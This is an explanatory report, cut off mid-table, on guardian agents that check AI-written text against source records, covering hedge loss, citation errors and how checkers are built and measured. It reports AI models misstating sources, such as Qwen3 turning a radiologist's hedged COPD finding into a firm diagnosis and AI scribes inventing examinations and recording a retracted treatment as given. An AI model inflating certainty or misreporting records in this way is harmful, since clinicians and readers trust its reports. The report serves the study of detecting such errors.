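# Guardian agents that check AI-written text against its sources: how they detect changed certainty and dates, and how reliable they are

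## What a guardian agent checks, and why certainty matters

A guardian agent is an AI system that oversees another AI system's work. One kind checks text written by an AI assistant, such as a summary of a patient's file, an answer based on a company's documents or a paragraph with citations. It compares each claim with its source record, meaning the document or database entry the claim draws on, and flags the claim if the record doesn't support it. The checker is the part that compares the two and produces the verdict.

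Some errors are easy to catch this way, such as a drug that appears nowhere in the patient's file. Others are harder to catch because the sentence still reads well. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a collection of chest X-ray reports. A radiologist noted more empty space than usual behind the breastbone and listed chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a long-term lung disease, as one possible explanation among others. When Qwen3 (8B), a small language model, paraphrased the passage, it dropped the hedge, the word or phrase that weakens commitment to a claim, and attributed the empty space to COPD. A doctor who relied on the paraphrase might start treating COPD too soon.

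To catch the change, a second system would need the radiologist's own words. COPD is a believable cause of the finding, so general medical knowledge alone gives no reason to flag the paraphrase. The system would also have to identify which sentence of the report the paraphrase restates and compare how firmly each version ties the finding to the disease. The two versions otherwise mostly match, so a test of whether they cover the same topic would pass this paraphrase. When Belem and colleagues scored rewrites for similarity of meaning with their originals, the scores stayed high on average even though certainty had often shifted.

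The radiologist offered COPD as one possible explanation, but the paraphrase presents it as the explanation. A guardian agent that has both texts can point out the difference and restore the hedge. *Hallucination correction*, Vectara's documentation for its commercial checker, describes the same process. The user submits an AI-written summary with one or more source documents, and the checker returns an explanation of each unsupported statement and a corrected summary with as few changes as possible.

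Hedges matter because people in medicine, law and science choose them to show how strongly the evidence supports a claim. Most of the models that Belem and colleagues tested strengthened claims more often than they weakened them. Claims can also become more certain over several rewrites. "There could be tiny pleural effusions" (small collections of fluid around the lungs) became "may be present" and then "are present". Neither change is large, which is a good reason to compare a text with the original record instead of the previous draft.

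### Where the term comes from

Vectara launched its Hallucination Corrector on May 13, 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Vectara launches Hallucination Corrector to increase the reliability of enterprise AI* (2025). CIO Dive called it a "guardian agent", and Vectara called it "the first of our Guardian Agents" in *Trusted AI*. In this use, a guardian agent finds and corrects statements that the sources don't support.

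A month later the research and advisory firm Gartner (2025) published a much wider definition. It covers assistants that help people review content and agents that carry out their own plans, "redirecting or blocking actions to align with predefined agent goals". Gartner divides guardian agents into three types. Reviewers check AI-generated output for accuracy and acceptable use, monitors track what AI systems do so that someone can follow up, and protectors adjust or block actions and permissions while a system is running. In *Meet Your Guardian Agent Overseeing AI*, the firm treats quality control of outputs as the first phase of the technology and shutting down rogue AI as the last.

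Later uses of the term lean towards checking actions. Gartner's first market guide to guardian agents, published in February 2026, describes them as agents that "supervise AI agents", according to The Hacker News (2026). In *GuardianAgentBench*, Naik, Xu and colleagues (2026), most of them at Vectara, test guardrails that intercept an agent's tool calls, which are requests to do things such as create a calendar event or cancel an order. The guardrail lets the call through, blocks it or sends back a correction, for instance that the user's ID is missing. None of this requires checking text against its sources, which is the narrower job covered here.

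### Truth, faithfulness and missing sources

This kind of guardian agent checks faithfulness, which is whether a text agrees with its source, even if the source is wrong. If later tests show that the patient has COPD and that it caused the empty space, the COPD paraphrase was right about the patient but still misreported the radiologist. A faithful paraphrase can also be false, because it repeats any mistake the radiologist made in reading the X-ray.

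*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes faithfulness from factual correctness in short answers to factual questions. An answer fails the paper's faithfulness rule if it contains any claim that the reference answer doesn't support. It fails the factual-correctness rule only if the reference contradicts a claim or if a specific, checkable claim is false. For example, if the question is who wrote *Frankenstein* and the reference answer is "Mary Shelley", then "Percy Shelley" and "Mary Shelley, in 1750" both fail both rules. "Mary Shelley, in 1818" fails only the faithfulness rule, because the date is right but isn't in the reference.

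Confusing factual correctness with faithfulness distorts measurements of AI judges. Valjakka and colleagues had people label 900 AI answers for factual correctness and compared those labels with the verdicts of seven AI judges. For most pairings of judge and answering model, agreement with the human labels improved when the judge was instructed to assess factual correctness instead of faithfulness. So some of the judges' apparent mistakes arose because they were assessing faithfulness while the human labels measured correctness. The researchers limit this criticism to open question answering, and accept that faithfulness is often the right target when summarising a given document.

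Their definitions also separate a claim that the source contradicts from one that it merely fails to support. This matters for hedges because "possibly explained by COPD" doesn't contradict "explained by COPD", but doesn't establish it either. A checker that looks only for contradictions will therefore miss certainty inflation, where a rewrite states a claim more firmly than its source does. A fact-checker will also miss it whenever the firmer claim happens to be true.

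Researchers use the word "hallucination" for both kinds of failure. *HalluLens* (2025) argues for reserving it for text that is inconsistent with the user's input or the model's training data, and using "factuality" for agreement with established knowledge about the world. It cites HaluEval, a test set that appears in surveys of both hallucination and factuality, as an example of the confusion. A reported "hallucination rate" therefore means little unless the reader knows which kind of failure the researchers counted.

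Whether the cited source exists is a separate and usually simpler check. *CiteAudit* (2026) defines a hallucinated citation as a plausible-looking reference for which no authoritative source matches all the essential details, such as title, authors, venue and year. A database search can often settle this without anyone reading the source. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Are Citations Wrong?*, cite a count of nearly 300 papers with at least one such reference at three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025.

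Liu and colleagues focus on the harder case, in which the source is real but the sentence citing it distorts it. People distorted sources long before AI assistants existed. A 2015 review of medical journals, which Liu and colleagues cite, found a total quotation error rate of 25.4%. In one case they describe, researchers had counted how many focus groups published studies used, and other authors cited the count as a recommendation. The original researchers protested that they had made no recommendation. They found the same kind of misreading in about half of the citing articles they assessed, and a search for missing sources would not have caught any of it.

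### Expressed certainty and internal confidence

Expressed certainty is how sure a text sounds about a claim, while internal confidence is a property of the model. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) links internal confidence to consistency. A confident model would probably repeat its answer if asked again, while an uncertain one would probably contradict it. The paper calls for a model's wording to match its internal confidence, a goal named "faithful uncertainty".

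*MetaFaith* (2025) describes a way to score how closely an answer's wording matches the model's confidence. The method splits the answer into assertions and gives each one two ratings from 0 to 1, for how decisive the wording is and for how confident the model is. The score is 1 minus the average gap between the two ratings. One example is "Obama is an American politician, possibly born in 1961". If the model's confidence is 1 for both assertions, but the wording rates 1 for the first and only 0.5 for the second because "possibly" understates its confidence in the birth year, the gaps are 0 and 0.5. Their average is 0.25, so the score is 0.75.

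That calculation doesn't use a source document. "Faithful" there means faithful to the model's own confidence, and a statement can meet that standard without being faithful to a record. If Qwen3 had been quite confident that COPD explained the empty space, its flat statement would have scored well while still hiding the radiologist's doubt from the reader. A checker can ignore the model's confidence and compare the text with its source.

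There is also some evidence that a model's own beliefs don't explain why it drops hedges. Belem and colleagues asked models how strongly they supported or opposed a set of scientific claims, then compared the answers with how certainty changed when the models rewrote those claims. They found no meaningful correlation.

### Kinds of mismatch

A changed hedge is one of several ways a text can depart from its source. In the table below, the appendectomy and diabetes examples are from *CuraView* (2026), which presents a system that detects errors in AI-written medical text. The side-effect and Twitter examples are from Liu and colleagues, and the pleural effusion example is from Belem and colleagues. The warfarin and breast cancer examples are made up for illustration.

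| Mismatch | Source record | AI-written text |
|---|---|---|
| Invented content | No mention of surgery | Previous appendectomy |
| Reversed meaning | No history of diabetes | History of diabetes |
| Wrong number | 30% of participants reported side effects | 50% of participants reported side effects |
| Changed certainty | There could be tiny pleural effusions | Tiny pleural effusions are present |
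| Changed date or tense | Took warfarin until March 2024 | Takes warfarin |
| Wrong scope | Sentiment analysis on Twitter faces difficulties | Sentiment analysis on all online social media faces difficulties |
| Wrong attribution | The patient's mother had breast cancer | The patient had breast cancer |

The invented appendectomy is hard to disprove because a file rarely states that an operation never happened. *CuraView* treats such a claim as suspicious because nothing in the file supports it. The diabetes error directly contradicts the file, so a checker can quote the line that refutes it.

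Some lists of error types don't mention certainty. Liu and colleagues sort incorrect citations into nine categories, including wrong numbers (which cover years), reversed meanings and over-generalisation, but none is specifically for a lost hedge. An annotator would have to put a change from "may cause" to "causes" in a neighbouring category. *CliniCIRCA* (2026), a study of AI-built timelines from psychiatric records, has a better list for a guardian agent in a hospital. Its marking scheme requires a rewritten event to preserve hedging such as "likely" or "concern for", along with negation, doses, time expressions and whether the event concerns the patient or a relative.

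A real error can fit more than one row of the table. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) audited three commercial AI scribes, programs that draft a doctor's notes from a consultation. Two of them produced physical examination findings for telephone calls. On one call, the clinician explained that an examination was impossible, but the note still included a physical examination section describing the patient's rash. This presented the patient's report as the doctor's observation, which changed the attribution and gave the claim more authority. The audit also found invented patient names and dates, and a treatment that the clinician had explicitly retracted but the notes recorded as already given.

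### Measuring a checker

A checker can miss an unsupported claim, or it can raise a wrong flag by flagging a claim that the source supports. Suppose it checks 100 claims, and the sources support 80 of them. It flags 24 claims, made up of 16 of the 20 unsupported claims and eight supported ones.

- Precision is the share of flags that point to real errors: 16 out of 24, or 67%.
- Recall is the share of real errors that the checker flags: 16 out of 20, or 80%.
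- Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of supported claims that the checker accepts. It accepts 72 out of 80, or 90%, so its balanced accuracy is 85%.

Some researchers, including Valjakka and colleagues, report the same information as error rates. The false-positive rate here is 10% (eight wrong flags among 80 supported claims), and the false-negative rate is 20% (four misses among 20 unsupported claims).

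Balanced accuracy is useful because ordinary accuracy can be high even for a checker that catches no errors. A program that never flagged anything would judge 80 of these 100 claims correctly, so its accuracy would be 80%, but its balanced accuracy would be 50%, the same as tossing a coin.

Precision depends heavily on how common errors are. If the same checker, with the same error rates, reviews 1,000 claims of which only 20 lack support, it still catches 16 of the 20, and its balanced accuracy is still 85%. But it also wrongly flags 98 of the 980 supported claims, so precision falls to 14%, and a reviewer would see about six false alarms for every real error flagged.

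## How a checker compares a text with its sources, step by step

Suppose an AI assistant writes this summary of a patient's file and cites two documents. (The patient and the documents are made up.)

> The patient's chest X-ray on 3 May showed pneumonia, and she started amoxicillin the same day (radiology report). It caused a rash, so her doctor switched her to doxycycline on 6 May (clinic letter).

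The finding in the radiology report is "patchy shadowing in the right lower lobe, possibly pneumonia", and the report contains nothing about treatment. In the clinic letter, the doctor writes, "I started amoxicillin on 3 May. It gave her a rash, so I changed it to doxycycline on 7 May."

The summary reads well but has three faults. It drops the radiologist's "possibly", cites the radiology report for a prescription that appears only in the clinic letter, and gives the wrong date for the change of drug. To find these faults, a checker splits the summary into claims, looks for the passages that bear on each claim, judges the claims against those passages and combines the verdicts. The guardian agent then acts on the result. Each of these steps can introduce errors.

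### Splitting the text into claims

The checker first turns the summary into claims that it can judge one at a time:

1. The patient's chest X-ray on 3 May showed pneumonia.
2. The patient started amoxicillin on 3 May.
3. Amoxicillin gave the patient a rash.
4. The patient's doctor switched her to doxycycline on 6 May.

A stricter splitter would add a fifth claim, that the rash was the reason for the switch.

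Claim 2 needs the date in place of "the same day", because nobody could check the claim without it. The "it" in the second sentence is riskier, because a splitter that took the word to mean the pneumonia would produce "Pneumonia gave the patient a rash", and the checker would flag a claim that isn't in the summary.

*CREDENCE* (Tran, Mai and Le, 2026) describes a program that repairs such gaps. Its example is a sentence about Albert Einstein that dates his theory of special relativity to 1905 and his Nobel Prize to 1921. A first split produces the claim "He received the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1921", and the program replaces "He" with Einstein's name. It also checks that every name, date and number in the original appears in at least one claim.

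A claim can still lose its date under that rule. When the program splits "Because the database crashed at 09:18 UTC, the website went offline", the second claim becomes "The website went offline". The check passes because the time is still in the first claim. The check would also miss the loss of "possibly", because it isn't a name, date or number. If an assistant correctly wrote "possible pneumonia" and the splitter dropped "possible", the checker would attribute the splitter's mistake to the assistant.

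Splitting a text into claims that are too small causes similar trouble. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) uses the example of a sentence that gives France's population as 64.5 million in 2026, excluding overseas departments. The smallest possible claim is "France has a population of 64.5 million", which a checker might reject if its source counts the overseas departments. Keeping the whole sentence together avoids this, but then one wrong year makes the entire claim fail. *TriQua* instead stores a core fact with the year and the exclusion attached as separate qualifiers. If only the year were wrong, the checker could point a reviewer to it and still count the other two parts as supported.

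Some evidence suggests that splitters do not reliably preserve the details that matter here. *ProvenanceGuard* (Alvarez, Rajan and colleagues, 2026) presents a checker for AI agents that draw on several tools, and compares its rule-based splitter with a reference list of 263 claims. The splitter found 93.5% of the reference claims, but it produced 382 claims in total. When a matched claim contained a value such as a date or a dose, the splitter preserved the value exactly only 56% of the time.

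### Finding the passage

The checker next finds the part of the source that bears on each claim. If the text cites a published paper, a tool such as *CiteAudit* can first confirm that the paper exists. The two documents in the example are short enough to read whole. With longer sources, a checker usually cuts the source into passages and ranks them by the words they share with the claim or by similarity of meaning. The checker in *RH-RAG* (Singh, 2026) takes the five most similar passages for each claim.

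If the search misses the right passage, the checker may flag a correct claim or misdescribe the error in an incorrect one. For example, if it finds only the opening of the clinic letter, it would report the switch to doxycycline as unverifiable, when in fact the date is wrong by a day. The search can also find a passage that makes an incorrect claim look supported. If a nurse's note elsewhere in the file mentions "pneumonia" without a hedge, a checker that reads the note first may accept claim 1.

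A judge's accuracy depends heavily on how much of the source it can read. In *CiteGuard*, Choi, Guo and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to judge citations that human scientists had written. It accepted 17% of the correct citations when it had only the abstract of the cited paper, and 36% when it had the full text. It accepted no incorrect citations in either case, so all its errors were rejections of correct ones, and the full text removed only some of these errors.

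Cutting a passage short has a similar effect. Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, warn that a checker that reads only the first part of each passage reports several times too many unsupported citations. Their checker reads overlapping windows of 600 characters and accepts a claim if any window supports it. This finds support anywhere in the passage but could miss hedges. If a list of diagnoses follows the words "possible explanations include", a window that starts halfway down the list contains some of the diagnoses without the hedge.

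Splitting and searching also depend on each other. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) tested whether splitting a claim improves the final verdict. On the PHEMEPlus dataset, splitting raised balanced accuracy by 4.9 points when each smaller claim came with its own evidence, but hardly changed it when every smaller claim came with the same evidence as the original. On the MMM-Fact dataset, splitting without matched evidence lowered balanced accuracy by 5.2 points. So a checker that splits a text but searches badly may do worse than one that doesn't split.

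### Judging each claim

A judge then decides whether the passage supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither, in which case the claim is unverifiable. A good judge that read only the cited document would reach these verdicts:

| Claim | Cited source | Relevant content | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray on 3 May showed pneumonia | Radiology report | "possibly pneumonia" | Unverifiable |
| Started amoxicillin on 3 May | Radiology report | Nothing about treatment | Unverifiable |
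| Amoxicillin gave her a rash | Clinic letter | "It gave her a rash" | Supported |
| Switched to doxycycline on 6 May | Clinic letter | Change on 7 May | Contradicted |

Many checkers merge the last two kinds of verdict into "not supported". This verdict is enough to trigger a flag, but it gives a reviewer less information about what to fix.

The oldest kind of judge still in wide use is the entailment classifier. It estimates whether the passage entails the claim (if the passage is true, the claim must be too), contradicts it or does neither. These classifiers are small enough to run on a hospital's or company's own computers, but they can be too strict. Goo and colleagues tested one on 208 pairs of scientific claims and passages that people had labelled. It caught 97% of the unsupported claims but accepted only 25% of the supported ones.

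Developers can also train a small model to check claims against documents, often on synthetic examples of supported and unsupported claims. According to *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026), MiniCheck showed in 2024 that such a model could match the much larger GPT-4 at this task. A small trained model can err in the opposite direction from an entailment classifier, by accepting unsupported claims. In Goo and colleagues' test, the 3-billion-parameter AttrScore accepted 90% of the supported claims but caught only 54% of the unsupported ones.

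A general language model can check claims without special training because the user can explain the task in a prompt. In *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification*, Do Rosario and Atef (2026) told OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to reject a claim if any important part was missing from the evidence, contradicted by it, wrong about a number or time, too broad, or embellished. A user could easily add an instruction about hedges. The main drawback is the cost, about $9 per 1,000 claims in their test, which adds up for a company that checks every sentence its assistants write.

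In 2026 several companies released a cheaper alternative, the decision model, which answers a question with probabilities and writes no text. *Can JEV Support Clinical Trial Criteria Assessment?* (2026) describes how to use one such model, TypeSafe's Jev. The user supplies a record, a question and a list of permitted answers. Jev returns its chosen answer and a probability for every option, but no explanation. For claim 1, it might return 0.30 for "supported", 0.05 for "contradicted" and 0.65 for "unverifiable".

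Jev also returns a confidence score, which rescales the highest probability so that an even split between the options scores 0 and certainty scores 1. With three options, a highest probability of 0.65 gives a score of (0.65 − 1/3) ÷ (1 − 1/3), or about 0.48, which is easy to mistake for a 48% probability. Outsiders know little about how Jev produces these numbers, because TypeSafe hasn't published Jev's architecture or training data. *Typed Decision Models* (2026) reports that in one study, four of Jev's 510 labels changed when the researchers ran the same questions again.

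Do Rosario and Atef compared Jev with GPT-6 Astra on 495 human-labelled claims. Jev cost 187 times less and had almost the same balanced accuracy (73.3% versus 73.8%). It wrongly rejected fewer supported claims than GPT-6 Astra, but it accepted 46 of the 198 unsupported claims, while GPT-6 Astra accepted 28, which matters for a guardian agent whose main job is to catch errors.

One compromise is to accept Jev's verdict when its probability is high and send the rest of the claims to GPT-6 Astra. This cut the cost by about two-thirds with no clear change in balanced accuracy. However, sending the same share of claims to GPT-6 Astra at random worked about as well, so there's no evidence that Jev's probabilities helped identify the claims it got wrong. The combined system also accepted 19% of the unsupported claims, more than GPT-6 Astra did alone.

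Fixed rules can supplement all of these judges. A simple program can compare "6 May" with "7 May" without understanding medicine, and it gives the same answer every time. But rules are literal, so they can reject claims that the source supports. Hobbs and Hinson use a rule that compares the numbers in a claim with those in its source. On their benchmark, it caught 29 unsupported claims and wrongly rejected 107 supported ones. These were about 0.5% of the claims of each kind, because supported claims were much more common, but a reviewer would still have seen nearly four wrong flags from the rule for every real error.

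### A panel of judges

GauntletScore is a commercial checker that combines several judges. It is designed to stop any single model from deciding a verdict and to let a reviewer trace how the system reached that verdict. Hobbs and Hinson, who founded the company that sells it, report that it performs as well as the best published checkers on a public benchmark.

The system first classifies the claim and identifies what needs checking. It then sends each part of the claim to separate AI models, which Hobbs and Hinson call readers, as a typed question (one with a fixed set of answers). Readers A and B are commercial decision models from different providers. Reader C is a slower, more expensive general language model, which the system uses unless A and B both find the claim supported with high confidence. An "evidence ledger" stores every answer with its reader, source and strength, so a reviewer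 can later see which reader flagged which part.

The system combines the answers with Bayes' rule, which says how far new evidence should move a belief. In terms of odds, the rule is:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the reader's answer would be if the claim were supported than if it weren't. GauntletScore starts at even odds and sets upper and lower limits on each ratio. Hobbs and Hinson keep the actual limits secret, so we'll assume they are 6 and 1/6.

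Claim 2 is that the patient started amoxicillin on 3 May, and the readers check it against the clinic letter. The odds start at 1 to 1, a probability of 50%. Reader A answers "supported" firmly enough to justify a ratio of 20, but the limit reduces it to 6, so the odds become 6 to 1, or 86%. Reader B answers "partly supported", which gets a smaller ratio of 2, so the odds become 12 to 1, or 92%. Without the limit, they would have reached 40 to 1, or 98%, mostly because of reader A's answer.

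Evidence that shares an origin counts only once. If a discharge summary had copied its account of the amoxicillin from the clinic letter, the odds would stay at 12 to 1. This matters in medical files because one mistaken sentence can reappear in many later notes. The readers can also share a weakness, so multiplying their ratios makes sense only if they tend to make different mistakes. Using readers from different providers doesn't guarantee that.

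GauntletScore treats contradictions more cautiously than support. If Readers A and B both report that the doctor changed the drug on 7 May, each answer could multiply the odds for claim 4 by 1/6. Together they would lower the odds to 1 to 36, a probability below 3%. A contradiction that only one reader reports doesn't count. When the readers disagree, a weighted vote decides. A claim with several parts holds only if all its parts hold.

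The two-reader rule reduces wrong flags but lets more errors through. On a sample of 2,992 claims, the panel accepted 2.7 percentage points more of the supported claims than Reader C did alone and caught 2.0 points fewer of the unsupported ones. If a claim has lost a hedge, Reader C checks it unless Readers A and B both confidently accept that the report establishes pneumonia. Readers A and B settled 20% of the benchmark claims by confidently agreeing in this way, and 98.7% of those decisions were correct.

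### Support in the cited source

The clinic letter in the patient's file supports claim 2, but the radiology report that the claim cites does not. A checker that pools all the evidence would accept the claim, while one that reads only the radiology report would mark it unverifiable. The most useful verdict is that the file supports the claim but the citation is wrong.

Alvarez and colleagues give a more serious example. An AI assistant writes that "according to the patient's chart", the diabetes drug empagliflozin reduced a mortality endpoint. A clinical trial may well have found this, but the chart can't show it. The sentence presents a result about a group of trial participants as a fact about this patient.

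A checker that pools evidence can also miss inflated certainty. Suppose a later note in the made-up file includes "treated for pneumonia". The checker might then accept "The X-ray showed pneumonia", although the radiologist was unsure and the later note doesn't change what the radiologist saw. Looking for support anywhere in the evidence is therefore a weaker test than looking for it in the cited source.

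ProvenanceGuard keeps sources separate by attaching an identifier to every tool result. For each claim, it picks the source with the most similar content and uses an entailment classifier to judge whether that source supports the claim. A separate rule checks that protected values, such as dates and doses, appear in the source. A statistical model combines these signals into a probability of support, and the claim passes if the probability is at least 0.65. The system then compares the source it found with the one the answer names or implies.

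Alvarez and colleagues tested ProvenanceGuard on 361 claims from 40 answers by a medical AI agent, using labels that human experts had reviewed. It blocked 138 of the 139 claims it should have blocked, but also 67 that the sources did support, for a precision of 67%. MiniCheck, which pools the evidence, detected unsupported claims almost as well. Unlike MiniCheck, ProvenanceGuard also identifies the source of each claim, and it did so correctly for 86% of the claims that had one.

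That figure fell to 50% on a harder test with many similar sources, and to 39% on cases where another document covered the same topic but belonged to the wrong patient or chart. The researchers also inserted 50 false attributions into answers, such as crediting a fact from the patient's record to the medical literature, and the system caught all 50. But these were obvious swaps between different kinds of source, and the harder test suggests that telling two similar charts apart is a much bigger problem. The recorded answers also can't be used to measure how often agents make such mistakes on their own.

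### Combining the verdicts and acting on them

Once the checker has judged every claim, it needs a rule for the text as a whole. RH-RAG, Singh's system for writing long documents from confidential files, uses a simple ratio:

coverage = supported claims ÷ all claims

It accepts a section if coverage is at least 0.8. In the example, a checker with access to both documents would find support for claims 2 and 3. Coverage would be 2 ÷ 4, or 0.5, and the summary would fail.

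This rule's weakness is that it counts every claim equally. A section with ten claims passes if eight have support, even if one of the other two states a tentative diagnosis as certain. ProvenanceGuard is stricter and blocks an answer if any claim fails. Similarly, *SciLens* (2026), a system for checking scientific claims, accepts a claim only if the evidence supports every central part of it.

Strict rules magnify the effect of a judge's wrong flags. If a judge wrongly rejects 10% of supported claims, and its mistakes are independent, a faithful answer with ten claims has only a 35% chance of having them all accepted. Singh saw a similar problem in legal documents after raising the coverage threshold to 0.9. The entailment classifier rejected valid claims because their specialised wording didn't appear in the retrieved passages, and the system made unnecessary revisions.

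When a section fails, RH-RAG turns the failed claims into new searches. A second model then uses the results to rewrite the unsupported sentences. Its instructions are to remove or weaken any claim that still lacks enough evidence. Here, weakening claim 1 to "possible pneumonia" would be the right repair. The system checks the new version and repeats the process up to three times.

Singh found that removing the checker lowered the system's faithfulness scores on literary, financial and legal documents. But those scores come from other automated checkers, one of which also relies on entailment, so they may miss some of the same errors as the first checker.

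A repaired answer can pass a system's own test without being very useful. ProvenanceGuard blocked 173 of 281 answers, and all 173 passed after repair. In 144 cases, however, the repair replaced whatever the system couldn't verify with a cautious reply that made no factual claim. This is safer than leaving in an unsupported statement, but the user may not get an answer. Automatic rewriting can also damage a correct sentence. Some guardian agents therefore only flag a claim for a person to review, while others block it before it enters a record.

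### A guard that moves or marks citations

In July 2026, Goo and colleagues published a guard that repairs a sentence's citation without changing the sentence. It works on answers from AI systems that read scientific papers. AttrScore, the small trained model, first checks whether the cited passage supports the sentence. If it doesn't, a standard search formula called BM25 ranks the other passages available to the AI system by how many words they share with the sentence. AttrScore then checks the top-ranked passage. If that passage supports the sentence, the guard moves the citation to it. Otherwise, the guard marks the citation as unverified and leaves the sentence in place for a person to review.

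In one example, an AI-written answer described attacks that people use to identify leaks of sensitive information. The cited passage mentioned only that developers train word embeddings (numerical representations of words) on potentially sensitive data. BM25 found another passage about how machine-learning models leak information, AttrScore accepted it, and the guard moved the citation there. In another, the answer claimed that a training method might need further alignment to work best. The cited passage only compared the method with an alternative, and no other passage supported the claim, so the guard marked it as unverified.

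The second judgement is needed because BM25 only matches words. In SciFact, a collection of scientific claims with human labels, supporting and refuting passages shared almost the same proportion of words with the claims. In the made-up summary, the guard could move claim 2's citation to the clinic letter. It couldn't fix claim 1 this way, because no document in the file establishes that the X-ray showed pneumonia.

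The researchers tested the search step on QASA, a set of 1,375 questions about research papers for which people had marked the supporting passages. BM25 ranked a correct passage first 69% of the time, compared with 3% for a random choice. The best language model reached 76%, and its advantage came from cases where the answer and the passage used different words. In real use, most of the citations that the guard rightly flagged had no supporting passage among those available.

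Which citations were flagged depended heavily on the judge. Goo and colleagues ran five judges on the same AI-written answers, produced by four open models with and without two literature-research systems, OpenScholar and PaperQA2. The share of citations flagged as unsupported ranged from about 3% to 18%. Much of the difference came from strict judges rejecting good citations. On a sample of 300 cited sentences, three of the judges mostly agreed about which citations were fine, but when one judge flagged a citation, another accepted it 60% to 80% of the time. A reported error rate for AI citations is therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers name the judge they used.

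Goo and colleagues choose how many errors the guard should catch, then set its threshold to match. AttrScore scores each citation by how likely the passage is to support the claim, and the guard flags every citation that scores at or below the threshold. The researchers set the threshold using split conformal calibration, a method that needs citations people have already found to be unsupported.

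Suppose there are 199 citations known to be unsupported, and the aim is to catch 90% of such citations. The method sorts their scores from lowest to highest and sets the threshold at the 180th, because 180 is 90% of 200 (the 199 citations plus one new one). If the new citation is also unsupported and comes from the same population, its score is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the order, so it has at least a 90% chance of falling at or below the threshold and being caught.

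A threshold set to catch 90% of unsupported citations did so on fresh examples from QASA. At that threshold, the guard flagged about 3% of the citations in OpenScholar's answers and 6% of those in PaperQA2's, few enough to review.

But the unsupported examples from QASA were easy because they paired a claim with an irrelevant passage from the same paper, and AttrScore usually gave them low scores. When the researchers applied the same threshold to 71 harder examples from SciFact, where the passage was on topic but didn't support the claim, the guard caught only 37%. Raising the threshold enough to catch 90% of these would flag about 46% of all citations in real use. The researchers expect real errors to fall somewhere between the easy and hard examples. A claim that has lost its hedge is probably near the hard end, because its source discusses the same finding in almost the same words.

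Another test used PubMedQA, which labels medical studies by whether they answered their research question yes or no. AttrScore's verdicts agreed with these labels barely more often than chance would predict. Goo and colleagues intended this result, because the guard checks whether a text is faithful to its source rather than whether it is true.

They advise against relying on the guard alone where safety is at stake, and recommend resetting the threshold for each new system by having people label at least 200 of its flagged citations. Labeling a random sample of all the system's citations would be safer, because the flagged ones leave out the unsupported citations that the guard missed, which are needed to tell whether the threshold is too low.

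## How a checker detects a change in certainty

In the made-up patient file, "possibly pneumonia" doesn't entail that the X-ray "showed pneumonia", because the shadowing could be an old scar. Likewise, "X may cause Y" doesn't entail "X causes Y", so a strict entailment test should reject claims that are more certain than their source.

The test is much weaker at detecting when a summary is less certain than its source. "X causes Y" ordinarily entails "X may cause Y", because anything that happens must be possible. If the radiologist had written "pneumonia" and the assistant "possible pneumonia", a checker could accept the summary, and the patient might wait longer for treatment. Readers would take "possible" to mean that the radiologist was unsure, because a stronger word was available. A test of logical entailment can miss this, since readers infer the doubt from the choice of word.

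Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, study rewrites that weaken claims. They asked language models to revise paragraphs from scientific papers to withstand peer review. Another model then listed the claims in each original and labelled each one as kept, strengthened, weakened, limited to the tested settings, retracted or dropped. One original paragraph said the authors' network "has better stability properties", but the revision said they "do not claim" this. An entailment test should catch that retraction, because the original does make the claim. It would accept "may have better stability properties", though, and would miss dropped claims because it checks only what the new text contains.

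An edit that weakens a claim can be unfaithful to the draft and still improve it. Two PhD students compared 58 claims from GPT-6 Astra's rewrites with the full papers. They agreed that the model had changed 48 of them, and both judged 28 of the changes warranted, mostly because the original claim went beyond the results. An author therefore needs to know whether an edit weakened or strengthened a claim before deciding whether to keep it.

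Running the entailment test in both directions recovers some of this information. If the source entails the rewrite but the rewrite doesn't entail the source, the rewrite is weaker. If only the rewrite entails the source, the rewrite is stronger. However, a summary that leaves out "in the right lower lobe" is also logically weaker than its source, so this method can't distinguish a lost detail from an added hedge.

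### What a yes-or-no verdict leaves out

Linguists treat certainty as a matter of degree. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) credits George Lakoff with arguing in 1973 that hedges can make a statement more or less fuzzy.

A verdict of "supported" or "unsupported" can't show how much the certainty has changed. If the source has "possible pneumonia", then "probable pneumonia" and "definite pneumonia" are both unsupported, although "definite" is a bigger change and more likely to lead to treatment. If the source has "definite pneumonia", a checker could accept both "probable" and "possible" as supported.

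In *RIGOURATE*, James, Xiao and colleagues (2026) replace the verdict with an overstatement score from 0 (well stated) to 1 (clearly overstated). They took a claim from a paper about how a model's numerical representations of sentences move during training and reworded it at several strengths, keeping the evidence the same. A version beginning "our observations suggest" scored 0.1. One describing a "consistent" movement scored 0.6, and one with the words "formally prove" scored 0.85, because the paper contained experiments but no proof.

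James and colleagues trained their system on scores from eight language models. To check those scores, two evaluators rated 30 claims. Their ratings agreed with the automated scores at 0.62 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. That's encouraging for a small sample. But the scoring scale has no values for understatement, so it can't show that a rewrite has added a hedge.

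A checker can measure the size and direction of a change in certainty by matching hedge words to a scale, scoring each text separately, asking a model which text sounds surer, or asking specific questions about dropped hedges. These methods can give different results on a pair of sentences from Belem and colleagues. A radiologist described an area of the right lower lung as "concerning for pneumonia". A language model, asked to simplify the sentence, wrote that a cloudy area indicated "a strong likelihood of pneumonia". Both versions contain a hedge, so the checker has to decide whether the second expresses more certainty.

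### Matching hedge words to a scale

The simplest method uses a list of hedges, each with a level of certainty. Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, built such a list for hospital notes, with help from a linguist and a clinician. They call each hedge or similar phrase a cue and sort the cues into five levels:

| Level | What the writer conveys | Example cues |
|---|---|---|
| Certain absent | The patient doesn't have the condition | "no", "negative for" |
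| Probable present | The condition is more likely than not | "likely", "probable" |
| Possible present | The condition is one reasonable possibility | "may represent", "cannot exclude" |
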